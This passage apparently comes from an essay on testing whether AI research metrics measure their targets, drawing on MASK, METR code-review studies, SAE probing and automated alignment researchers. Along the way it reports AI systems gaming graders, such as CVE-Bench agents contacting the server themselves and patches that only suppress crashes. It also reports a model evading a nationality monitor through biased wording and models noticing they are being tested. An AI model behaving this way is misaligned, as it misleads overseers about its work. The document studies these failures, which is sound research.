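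Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall low enough, and perhaps none can. If the recommender had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, maximising the proxy would have left everyone better off, raising the true value from 12 to 14.1. Compactness is too strong because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can surely still fail in such a world.

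Neth suggests replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy omits something that is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that thing at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than at the start. The recommender in the table meets the condition. With no community well-being, the best true value it could reach is about 17.3, less than the 18 it began with.

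This seems the better account, and a research group can turn it into a question. What property does our method have now that the metric doesn't measure, and that we couldn't accept losing completely? For a detector scored on the share of lies it catches, one answer is that it flags few honest statements. The detector that flags everything has lost this property, so it is useless despite its perfect score.

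Both results concern the long run, so they don't establish how soon the trouble starts. A proxy can be a good guide for a while, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly switch the proxy to whichever attributes currently matter most. Neth replies that this requires measuring the things that were too difficult to measure in the first place. Neth prefers to stop when the true value starts to fall, which requires less information, but somebody still has to notice the fall. A group still has to work out how its particular proxy would fail, because the theory doesn't cover that.

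### Which stories are worth testing?

One could object that anyone with some imagination can tell a failure story about any proxy. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides a story is compelling enough to act on. Christiano answered that he has a low bar and treats a story as plausible until something shows it isn't.

Christiano rejects a training method if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to disaster. This standard suits him because he is looking for a method with no such story (he guessed that the chance of finding one was 25 to 50 per cent), and rejecting a candidate on paper takes little work. A group that works with a proxy has already accepted something imperfect, and would have to reject every proxy by this standard. Testing each story also takes time, so the group needs a stricter standard for which stories to take seriously.

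First, the story must predict something that would be surprising if the proxy were working. The story about deleted admissions does this, but "The model might be lying in a way that no test can reveal" doesn't, because it predicts the same results an honest model would produce. It could still be true, and the group should write it down as an assumption, but more tests of the same kind won't help settle it.

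It also matters how easily the failure would arise in ordinary work. A table of memorised answers would score highly on almost any benchmark, but nobody is likely to build one by accident. Agents that give up are much more common, so the flaw in τ-bench could distort a comparison between two normal agents if one gives up more often.

Odd results are a good source of stories about how a proxy could diverge from its target, because they already need explaining. Zhu and colleagues advise looking at outliers, because agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking ability, they noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack, in which the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The benchmark checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so the agents could contact it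 themselves without attacking the application. When Zhu and colleagues blocked this route, the agents' success rates fell by 10 per cent.

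## Second question: what does the metric leave out?

A metric can reward the wrong thing, or it can measure only part of what we want. τ-bench has the first problem, because an agent that does nothing earns credit without understanding any request. Tests that check whether new code works have the second problem, because programmers do want working code, but code that nobody can read can still pass.

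If a metric rewards the wrong thing, a higher score isn't evidence of progress, and the group has to change the scoring. The score from a metric that covers only part of the target is still good evidence about that part, so the group can keep the metric, claim less based on it, and examine the rest some other way.

Heavy optimisation can turn a partial metric into a wrong one. Many benchmarks for AI that repairs security flaws check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does, which is just part of a proper repair. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a patch for the programming language PHP that stops a crash by throwing an error whenever the input looks unusual, which breaks calls that PHP should handle. Other patches block the path to the crash but leave the flaw in place. The Northwestern University researchers behind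 the work call these "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the user thinks the problem is solved. If developers select hard for stopping crashes, the score won't steer them away from such patches.

### Finding the missing parts

A group can look for what its metric omits in four steps:

1. List the parts of the target.
2. Mark which parts the metric covers.
3. Read raw outputs that scored well.
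4. Have people judge a sample of outputs without seeing the scores.

MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, shows why the reading is necessary. Each MASK scenario has one key statement, and the label depends on whether the model's reply contradicts it. In one scenario, the staff of a church know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model answers yes, but it invents two reassuring details, that the pests stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional pest control service is dealing with them. The label is still "honest", because the model told the truth about what the staff knew.

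Someone listing the parts of deception would probably include invented details, and would see that a label based on one statement can't cover them. Anyone who read the reply would notice this too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports many ambiguous cases like this. When the three read the transcripts, they often disagreed with MASK's label and agreed with a language model that had judged the whole conversation. An obvious repair, using that model's verdicts as the labels, would make it impossible to compare the model fairly with a probe, because the model would score 100 per cent by definition if it were entered as a lie detector.

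MASK was designed mostly to compare how often different models lie. The omission matters less for that purpose, because a real difference between models would probably still show up.

The sample that people judge should include some low-scoring outputs, because a metric can also miss successes. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct repair and a test for it. The test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

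### When nobody can label the examples

The four steps depend on people being able to recognise the target when they see it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A model deceives strategically when it tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Whether a reply qualifies depends on what the model believes, what it wants its audience to believe, and why, but benchmarks mostly record what the model says.

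It can be hard to tell whether an AI model misleads strategically, as a poker player does when bluffing to change what an opponent thinks, or by reflex, as a stick insect misleads birds without trying to. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which approved or rejected them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have just picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about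 its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, has probably just learned that whining works.

MASK may also mislabel role-play as deception. One scenario casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after an incident that nobody else knows about. The president asks whether the documents are secure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are. MASK would label this dishonest. But the reply opens "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and continues like a novel, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most probably written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real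 users. They acknowledge that being asked may have made it suspicious. A detector of strategic deception might well be right not to flag this reply, but MASK's label would count that as an error. At least for this use, then, MASK misses the lies about the church and may also penalise a correct answer about the secret agent.

This problem seems to be growing. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Notes*, a collection of research updates from the evaluation organisation METR, report that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often by noticing that the setting looks fake.

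Prompts can also change what a model believes. If researchers tell Gemini in its system prompt that it is Qwen, a different company's model, it tells users that it is Qwen. A benchmark that compared this with what Gemini says elsewhere would record a lie. But Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, which suggests that it had come to believe it. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini went back to its own identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They take this contrast as evidence against the simpler explanation that Gemini was obeying instructions. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that was only obeying instructions would also stop pretending when told to.

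Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and conclude that each is useful but none is enough alone.

| Workaround | Attraction | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts |
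| Label examples by the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is rarely ambiguous | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into a model organism | Researchers choose the belief, so they should know when the model contradicts it | They still have to check that the belief took hold, which is harder if the model hides it |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks |
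| Hope that detectors built on simple lies also catch strategic ones | Machine learning methods have often generalised in this way | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

If the labels came from written reasoning, the imaginary detector that only looks for "I should lie now" would get a perfect score. Beliefs trained into a model look more promising when they affect something besides what the model says about them. For example, a model's belief about the user's sex can change its advice even while it refuses to reveal the belief.

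How much the difference between habit and strategy matters depends on the target. A company that wants its chatbot to stop telling customers falsehoods can ignore it, because the falsehoods do the same harm either way. Smith and colleagues need to distinguish the two because they want to catch a model that would deliberately undermine its developers' tests.

They also suggest a way to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, so each should win about half the time. The researchers then give one player the lie detector. If that player starts to win more often, the detector is useful. In Werewolf, though, where a few players secretly hold the role of werewolf and have the most reason to lie, a detector could do well by recognising the role rather than the lying. Current models may also need private notes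 to lie well, and an opponent who can read those notes doesn't need a detector.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can usually say what is wrong with a piece of code, so a coding metric can be compared with their judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025) does this for 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and on average 38 per cent of its attempts passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept as it stood, including four that had passed the tests.

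METR looked for five kinds of fault. In the table below, the counts are attempts with each fault. (Two of the tasks needed no documentation.)

| Part of an acceptable contribution | Do the developers' tests cover it? | Faulty among 11 that failed the tests | Faulty among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code does what the task requires | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| The agent wrote adequate tests of its own | No | 10 | 4 |
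| Documentation | No | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting and similar conventions | No | 8 | 3 |
| Other qualities, such as readability | No | 7 | 2 |

Passing the tests made a large difference only to the part of the work that they cover, though four passing attempts are far too few to establish this. One task called for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one, but it was longer, ignored an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this. The average for all four passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the whole task takes, so the tests measured real progress but not all of it.

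METR's own staff made these judgements, and the two projects have unusually high standards. In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of the software reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect strictness or inconsistency. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent. After the adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and roughly half the patches that passed the tests would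 not have been accepted. Without the human patches, the gap would have looked like 35 points. Any group that asks people to judge its outputs should include some known good ones for the same reason.

The maintainers couldn't run tests, though, so METR told them that the patches had passed. If this made them less alert to code that didn't work, the real gap is larger.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that a sizeable share of the rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style, and the tests should have caught those errors. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also affects METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The article puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on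 the maintainers' decisions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The models are also old now. Help Net Security reports that in the more recent Northwestern study of 112 security bugs, the newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 per cent. That study compares a narrow automated check with a broader one, so it doesn't show how maintainers would judge the patches that passed both.

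What maintainers accept is itself a proxy for good code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had accepted 73.5 per cent of the AI contributions it examined. This rate is much better than METR's result, but it comes from real submissions that reorganised existing code, not single attempts at benchmark problems, and acceptance doesn't prove quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most of the accepted fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the original slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. Reviewers asked for a speed measurement in only 3 per cent of rejections.

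Human review is expensive, so a group may want to use AI judges instead. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model on a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. The model may have judged that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour. A group that uses an AI judge should read its comments as well as count its verdicts.

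### How many benchmarks come with a justification?

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. That figure includes even papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

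The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are less reliable than they look.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. The most useful items for finding omissions are stating which aspects of the target have been excluded and measuring its components separately. The reviewers judged that 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks had a target with several components. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is one such benchmark. Its creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score can't show which of them a model lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest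 marking how much of each skill a problem requires.

Another item is an error analysis to check whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the target. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the point. The metric then also measures formatting skill, a problem the group will miss if it looks only for what the metric leaves out. The group can fix this by testing formatting separately or letting the model try again.

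### The cost of adding metrics

When a metric leaves something out, the natural response is to measure that too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for code. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and presents a benchmark with six requirements for an acceptable patch: it must solve the problem, break nothing else, follow the project's build and formatting rules, include meaningful tests, change only what it needs to, and be well written. Each requirement has its own check. For example, the benchmark runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where meaningful tests should fail. This catches the weakness that maintainers overlooked in many of the fixes for slow code.

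Other checks depend on a language model's judgement. In one task, agents had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, so no ordinary test would fail, but a later change to the function could send the lines to different places.

More measurements also mean more results to choose from. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 51.8 per cent on all 150. Lu and colleagues published all three, along with a separate pass rate, but an advertiser or a critic could quote whichever suited them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about a later version, shows only the score on the 100 hardest tasks. (Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0.)

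Researchers have the same freedom in the analysis. METR's main estimate was that maintainers' acceptance of AI patches rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Without the adjustment for human patches, the difference was 15.5 points, and with only the leading models, it was 4.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR published these alternatives and treats the trend as weak evidence. The size of the gap between test scores and acceptance is much more secure, because it stayed between 18 and 35 points in the same four analyses.

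Some good results will come from luck alone. Suppose a new method changes nothing, and a group scores it on ten independent metrics, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real metrics usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but a group that reports only its best result will still mistake luck for improvement fairly often.

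Combining everything into one number requires someone to set the weights, and that choice is hard to see in the result. In FrontierCode, maintainers still decide which requirements a patch must meet, but a patch that fails any of them scores zero, so tidy formatting can't make up for code that doesn't work.

It is better to name one main metric before seeing any results and use the others only as warnings. A bad result on a secondary metric can weaken the group's claim, but a good one can't make up for a poor main score. The group will then get false alarms instead of false successes, and checking a false alarm only requires reading some outputs.

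## Third question: does the result hold on a different distribution?

A group can work on the first two questions with cases it already has, but it needs new cases for the third. It keeps its method the same, changes the conditions and measures again. The difference between the old and new cases is a distribution shift.

Nearly every method fails under some distribution shift, so a failure is most informative when the shift resembles the change from the proxy to the target. If the imaginary lie detector stops working on Finnish conversations, that matters a great deal to an auditor who checks them, but very little to a company whose models only write English.

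### Choosing the shift

The group should already have written down on its page how the target differs from the proxy. The collected lies all come from one model, with one size and one training recipe, in conversations that researchers staged. The model the auditor will face may differ in all these respects, and the group can imitate each difference now.

| How the target differs | A shift the group can test |
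|---|---|
| Other subjects and wording | Lies from a source that played no part in developing the detector |
| A larger model | Develop the detector on a small model, then test it on the largest one available |
| Another training recipe | Lies from another company's model, or from the same model after further training |
| Nobody staged the lies | Lies that people came across in ordinary use, even if there are only a few dozen |

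Testing the detector on a random tenth of the 1,000 lies, held out from training, shows only whether it has memorised particular examples. The held-out lies share the quirks of the rest, so this doesn't test the detector on a different distribution.

It helps to change one thing before changing several, because a single change shows what a method is sensitive to. Combined changes are closer to real use, where many things can differ at once. *Legible Failures* (2026) compares a model's own confidence with a probe that detects when the model has mixed up facts in its prompt. The researchers trained the probe once, then changed either the vocabulary, the distracting text around the facts, or the amount of interfering material. The probe still outperformed the model's confidence in all six models under each single change, but in only five when two changes were combined.

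### A lower score or a different winner

Suppose detector A catches 90 per cent of the collected lies and detector B catches 80, so the group chooses A. On new lies, A catches 70 per cent and B catches 60. Anyone who promised the auditor 90 per cent overstated A's performance, but the group was still right to choose A. If A had caught 50 per cent of the new lies and B 60, the group would have chosen the wrong detector.

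The ranking is enough to choose between methods, but deciding whether to rely on the chosen method also requires looking at the fall in performance, because the auditor needs to know how many lies will get through.

The ranking of models can reverse completely on a different distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes models that classify images of digits in which colour is a partly misleading clue. Models that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones when few of the training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were. In a second experiment, with satellite images, the reversal disappeared if training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

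One shifted test may not settle the ranking either. Several image benchmarks are meant to measure how well a method resists misleading clues, but *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that they rank methods differently. Methods that did well on the popular Waterbirds benchmark tended to do badly on NICO++. A group that gets a clear ranking from one shifted test should try a second before trusting the ranking.

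### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a distribution shift to help decide what to do about SAEs. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that simpler tools did not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in March 2025.

The team chose the task of detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. Researchers can score it objectively, people outside interpretability care about it, and the team expected SAEs to have an advantage on it.

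The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in a model's activations at one point. With so many weights, it can easily pick up misleading clues. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. If those features correspond to concepts such as danger or violence, a sparse probe should have to rely on what makes a request harmful. The team therefore predicted that sparse probes would generalise better to unfamiliar requests.

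The experiment used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution and 3,850 examples from a different one. The shifted examples came from other datasets and included new disguises. The team put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, using four jailbreaks in training and keeping two for the shifted set. It also made harmless requests that look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a nasty text, and again kept some variants for the shifted set. A harmful request still counted as harmful even if its disguise fooled the model into answering. The shift was well chosen, because people who attack a real chatbot will invent disguises after its developers have trained their detector.

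The team scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, sparse probes were nearly perfect on validation examples but distinctly worse on shifted ones, the opposite of the prediction. The team wondered whether its SAEs had seen too little chat data, so it trained them further on chats. The extra training closed only about half the gap.

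The team also trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to find out whether the SAE had discarded anything useful. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored about 0.002 lower on familiar requests and about 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar requests would have made the loss seem negligible.

### What did the defeat show?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims for SAEs. He would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than ordinary ones, even if an SAE broke a model's activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

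Marks thinks good SAEs would have lost this contest about as often as bad ones. If so, by the ratio used earlier to judge a proxy, the loss is weak evidence about their quality. The team partly agrees. In hindsight, it was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed or blurred the right concepts. They may also represent misleading clues as cleanly as real ones, in which case using few features offers no protection. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

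A member of the team replied to Marks that if people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted sparse probes that came close to linear ones, but thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of usefulness, but not as a test of whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. A group planning a similar test could avoid much of this argument by asking a sceptic beforehand what each result would show.

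The team called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". It also considered other researchers' findings that SAEs did badly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. SAEs had known technical flaws too, and most of their clear successes were in rather contrived settings. For all these reasons, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and moved to other work, including model organisms of deception. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it did not consider them useless.

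### A wider test, and what SAEs were still good for

Some of the supporting evidence came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 datasets. Its test case was a hypothetical researcher who already has five kinds of classifier, adds SAE probes and uses whichever does best on validation data. In ordinary conditions, this researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets and get slightly worse results on average than without SAE probes. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than a plain linear probe when many labels were wrong.

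The researchers shifted the test examples for eight datasets, for instance by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain linear probes generally did better than SAE probes on these too. One SAE feature, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at recognising sentences containing the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The feature detected something much closer to an English expression than to the concept its label described. Removing features that looked irrelevant helped only a little, so misleading clues were not the main problem.

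Some apparent advantages of SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. When SAE probes could use every word of a text and the ordinary probes only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the figure dropped to 8.7 per cent.

SAEs did help both groups find faults in their data. While preparing its experiment, the Google DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training its probes, so the linear probe's better result was partly due to the SAEs.

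Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe could also find the sentences with suspect labels, but Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs made the work much easier. SAEs seem more useful for suggesting what to look for than for classifying things that people can already label.

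The linear probe's near-perfect score was less conclusive than it looked. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which the 2025 experiment wasn't designed to test. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) matches harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Probes that separate broad collections well may still score the harmful request higher within each pair, but a harmless request in one pair can score higher than a harmful request in another. A threshold low enough to catch most harmful requests therefore blocks many legitimate ones. The linear probe beat the sparse ones on unfamiliar disguises, which is a good reason to prefer it but not to expect near-perfect results in a real product.

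### The cleanest test set transferred worst

Testing whether a result on constructed cases holds on natural ones is difficult because natural cases are often rare and somebody has to label them. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Such reasoning is unfaithful if it didn't produce the answer, for instance because the model settled on an answer first and then made up a justification.

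The benchmark FaithCoT-Bench contains about 1,300 human-labeled pieces of reasoning, but the annotators marked only 340 as unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues needed more examples, so they constructed some by two methods.

In the *instructed* version, a model received the correct answer to a mathematics problem and an instruction to write a justification for it. In all seven models tested, probes without access to the instruction could distinguish these justifications from solutions in which the model had worked out the same correct answer itself.

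In the *hinted* version, they asked a model again about problems it had got wrong, adding that the user thought the answer was a particular value, which was correct. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they counted its reasoning as unfaithful. This set is much messier. The faithful examples come from problems the model had solved and the unfaithful ones from problems it had failed, so difficulty alone could help predict the label. A probe that read only the question scored about 0.65. The original failures were also partly luck, since the model solved 59 per cent of those problems on another attempt without the hint.

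The researchers then tested probes from both sets on the human-labeled reasoning. These are the average scores for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe's training examples | Human-labeled reasoning with wrong answers | Human-labeled reasoning with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Hinted | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the 0.616 differs significantly from chance. Difficulty is unlikely to explain it, because the probe that read only the question scored 0.413 on the same test. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the cleanest and most controllable set was the least valid proxy for the natural phenomenon.

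A likely reason is that the instruction was the main difference between the two halves of the clean set. A probe could do well there by detecting that the model was following an instruction to justify something, but unfaithful reasoning that arises by itself involves no such instruction. Some deception probes similarly detect instructions to deceive.

This result is a good reason to be wary of instructed examples, but it is weak support for hints. A score of 0.616 is too low to be very useful. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, probes from the hinted mathematics problems did no better than chance. With hints built around logic questions instead, the pattern reversed, and the probes transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. The human-labeled samples are small enough to hide a modest effect, so probes from the instructed set may also transfer slightly.

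The human labels are also a stand-in. About 69 per cent of the reasoning that annotators called unfaithful led to a wrong answer, and the annotators may have known which answers were wrong when they judged it. The benchmark's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers until its maintainers corrected it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have swapped the two columns of the table. Angdembay and colleagues therefore recommend checking labels against the raw data and testing any constructed set against natural cases before relying on it.

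### Do small training runs pick the right data?

Developers often compare possible training datasets on small models before using one for a large model. Researchers can test this proxy by training large models on each dataset, which is expensive, and counting how often the dataset that did best on the small models also does best on the large ones.

For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better in the largest. They call the share of pairs where the two sizes agree *decision accuracy*, and distinguish it from the error in predicting the large model's score. Predictions from a small model can badly underestimate every score and still rank every pair correctly.

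Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models gave useful rankings on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but almost nothing short of the full training run did on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

The choice of metric also affected the result. On two coding benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative about the data. When the researchers instead measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from roughly chance to 80 per cent, so the best metric for the proxy differed from the one they wanted to predict.

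If recipe A is better for small models but recipe B overtakes it at a larger size, a ranking at one small size can't reveal that. Extending the trend across several sizes might, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of doing so, and none gave better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same amount of compute.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that once developers have chosen a dataset for a large model, they tune the training settings to suit it. The discussion so far has assumed the same settings for every model of a given size. Developers need the dataset that performs best after tuning, which a small run with fixed settings may not identify.

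The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each training step. Wang and colleagues compared a popular dataset with a version that had been more strictly deduplicated. For a model with 125 million parameters, the original dataset gave better results than the stricter version at one common learning rate, but worse results at a slightly higher one.

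They explain the reversal by approximating how a single step changes the loss on validation data, ℓ_val, where a lower loss is better:

Δℓ_val ≈ −η (∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ) + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss on the training data. The first term measures how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. The second term depends on H, the curvature of the validation loss, and reflects the harm from overshooting. It grows with the square of η, so it hardly matters at low learning rates but can dominate at higher ones.

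Suppose a step on dataset A improves the loss by 10η − 30η², and a step on dataset B improves it by 8η − 10η² (the numbers are invented). At η = 0.05, A improves the loss more, by 0.425 compared with 0.375 for B. Raising η to 0.2 without changing either dataset reverses the order, with B improving the loss by 1.2 and A by 0.8.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 data recipes this way and compared the ranking with one from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones (1 means the same order). The better proxy looks less like the target, since nobody would train a large model so slowly, but it is better at putting the recipes in the right order, which is what matters.

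Both studies stop at models with 1 billion parameters, so developers working with much larger ones still have to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues prove that low learning rates preserve the order, but only for a much simpler kind of model.

### When AI agents optimise the proxy

AI agents can now optimise a proxy much faster than people can, which makes it more important to test on data they haven't seen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem is itself a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The metric is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

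(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poorer there.

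Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78, while the best method had scored 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

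The agents also found shortcuts that still worked on shifted tests, which used different or harder problems. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On the code task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues recommend trying such methods on entirely new datasets, because a shift in difficulty alone won't expose a flaw in how researchers built the data.

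The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test set, which included shifted examples. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Once people or agents select methods by their score on a shifted set, that set becomes part of the proxy.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment with more precautions. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For each kind, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, while another stayed hidden from them. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

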